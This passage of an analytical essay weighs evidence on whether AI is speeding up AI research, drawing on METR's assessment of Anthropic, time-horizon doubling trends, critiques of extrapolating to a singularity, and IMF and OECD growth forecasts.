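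Models like the one above also treat a better AI as a larger number of identical researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing produces on automated tasks, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Raising efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, which may achieve little while they still cannot do the hardest tasks. The bottleneck argument therefore applies inside a laboratory too. Kremer made a similar simplification when he counted potential inventors without distinguishing them by ability.

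### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published the most direct evidence so far about this narrower loop. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

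To double the pace of research, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, or else also help people with much of the work they still do. If it did a quarter of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go only a third faster.

Anthropic's model Claude has also become better at judging what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

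Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR compared the recent rate of progress with only one earlier rate, and we can't tell from two rates whether progress will keep accelerating or has sped up once and will now hold steady.

Davidson (2026) returned to the question in *Updates from METR report*, a week after METR's assessment. He broke the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence strengthens the case for all three, especially the first. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled even though its computing power was growing no faster than before. If progress could go no faster than the scarcest input allows, as the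 strictest bottleneck view holds, extra labour should have made little difference. He therefore thinks the assessment rules out that view, but not a later shortage of computing for experiments, which he always found more plausible. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable", but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

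### Time horizons and the mistake of 1961

METR also measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models have gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continues, the horizon will pass 80,000 hours, a human working life, in 2030. The measure would fail by then, because nobody could time a person on a task that long.

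The doublings have also become shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. The latest figure, for 2026, is 110. On a hyperbola, doubling times fall in a straight line and reach zero at the singular date. A line through the figures for 2024 and 2025 reaches zero in 2027, but a line through the figures for 2025 and 2026 reaches it in the early 2030s. Stine trusted a date like that in 1961, based on speeds that covered thousands of years. The AI doubling times cover only a few years, during which METR changed its set of tasks.

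The doubling time is fairly robust over the period that METR has measured. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace that is little more than four months of progress.

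It is harder to say what a doubling means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each step is the same size, so whether it is growing exponentially depends on what people choose to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, demonstrates the problem with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the earlier progress, but not the progress since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

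Nearly all these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the acceleration it could measure was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct answers. METR has added some tasks that require judgment, and the models do worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program. If AI research depends on such choices, a rapidly lengthening time horizon will make that research seem closer to running without people than it is.

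### From the laboratory to the world economy

AI can save scientists in other fields time without speeding up their discoveries by the same amount. Suppose it does seven hours of the work in a chemist's fifty-hour week. If the chemist puts all of that time back into research, the week produces about 16 percent more. But if the extra hours go into new hypotheses and the laboratory can't test them any faster, the backlog of untested ideas grows. Testing then limits the pace of discovery, as it did with the drug that takes nine years to test.

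People and organisations may also change much more slowly than the technology. This would explain how Anthropic's research could speed up so much while most of the economy carried on as before. A software company can reorganise its work around a new model within weeks, but a hospital has to retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. Erdil and Besiroglu would answer that the profits from automation give firms a very strong reason to hurry. That is true, but a drug company still has to wait for its trial results.

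So far, world growth is well within its usual range. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the International Monetary Fund expects growth to fall from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, then rise to 3.4 percent in 2027. Much of the slowdown comes from an oil shock, which the boom in AI spending has partly offset. Building data centres raises output whether or not the computers in them make anyone more productive, so AI investment can add to growth before AI replaces any researchers.

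The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which mostly represents rich countries, put global growth in 2026 at 3.2 percent in its December forecast, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). It estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Less than 10 percent of people use it every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised around it. Adding the full 0.6 points to the 3.3 percent growth that the OECD forecasts for both 2027 and 2028 would shorten the world economy's doubling time from 21 years to 18, while Davidson's threshold is under three years. If output were already funding enough AI researchers to speed up the whole economy, the growth rate would be rising from year to year, but the OECD forecasts the same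 rate for both years.
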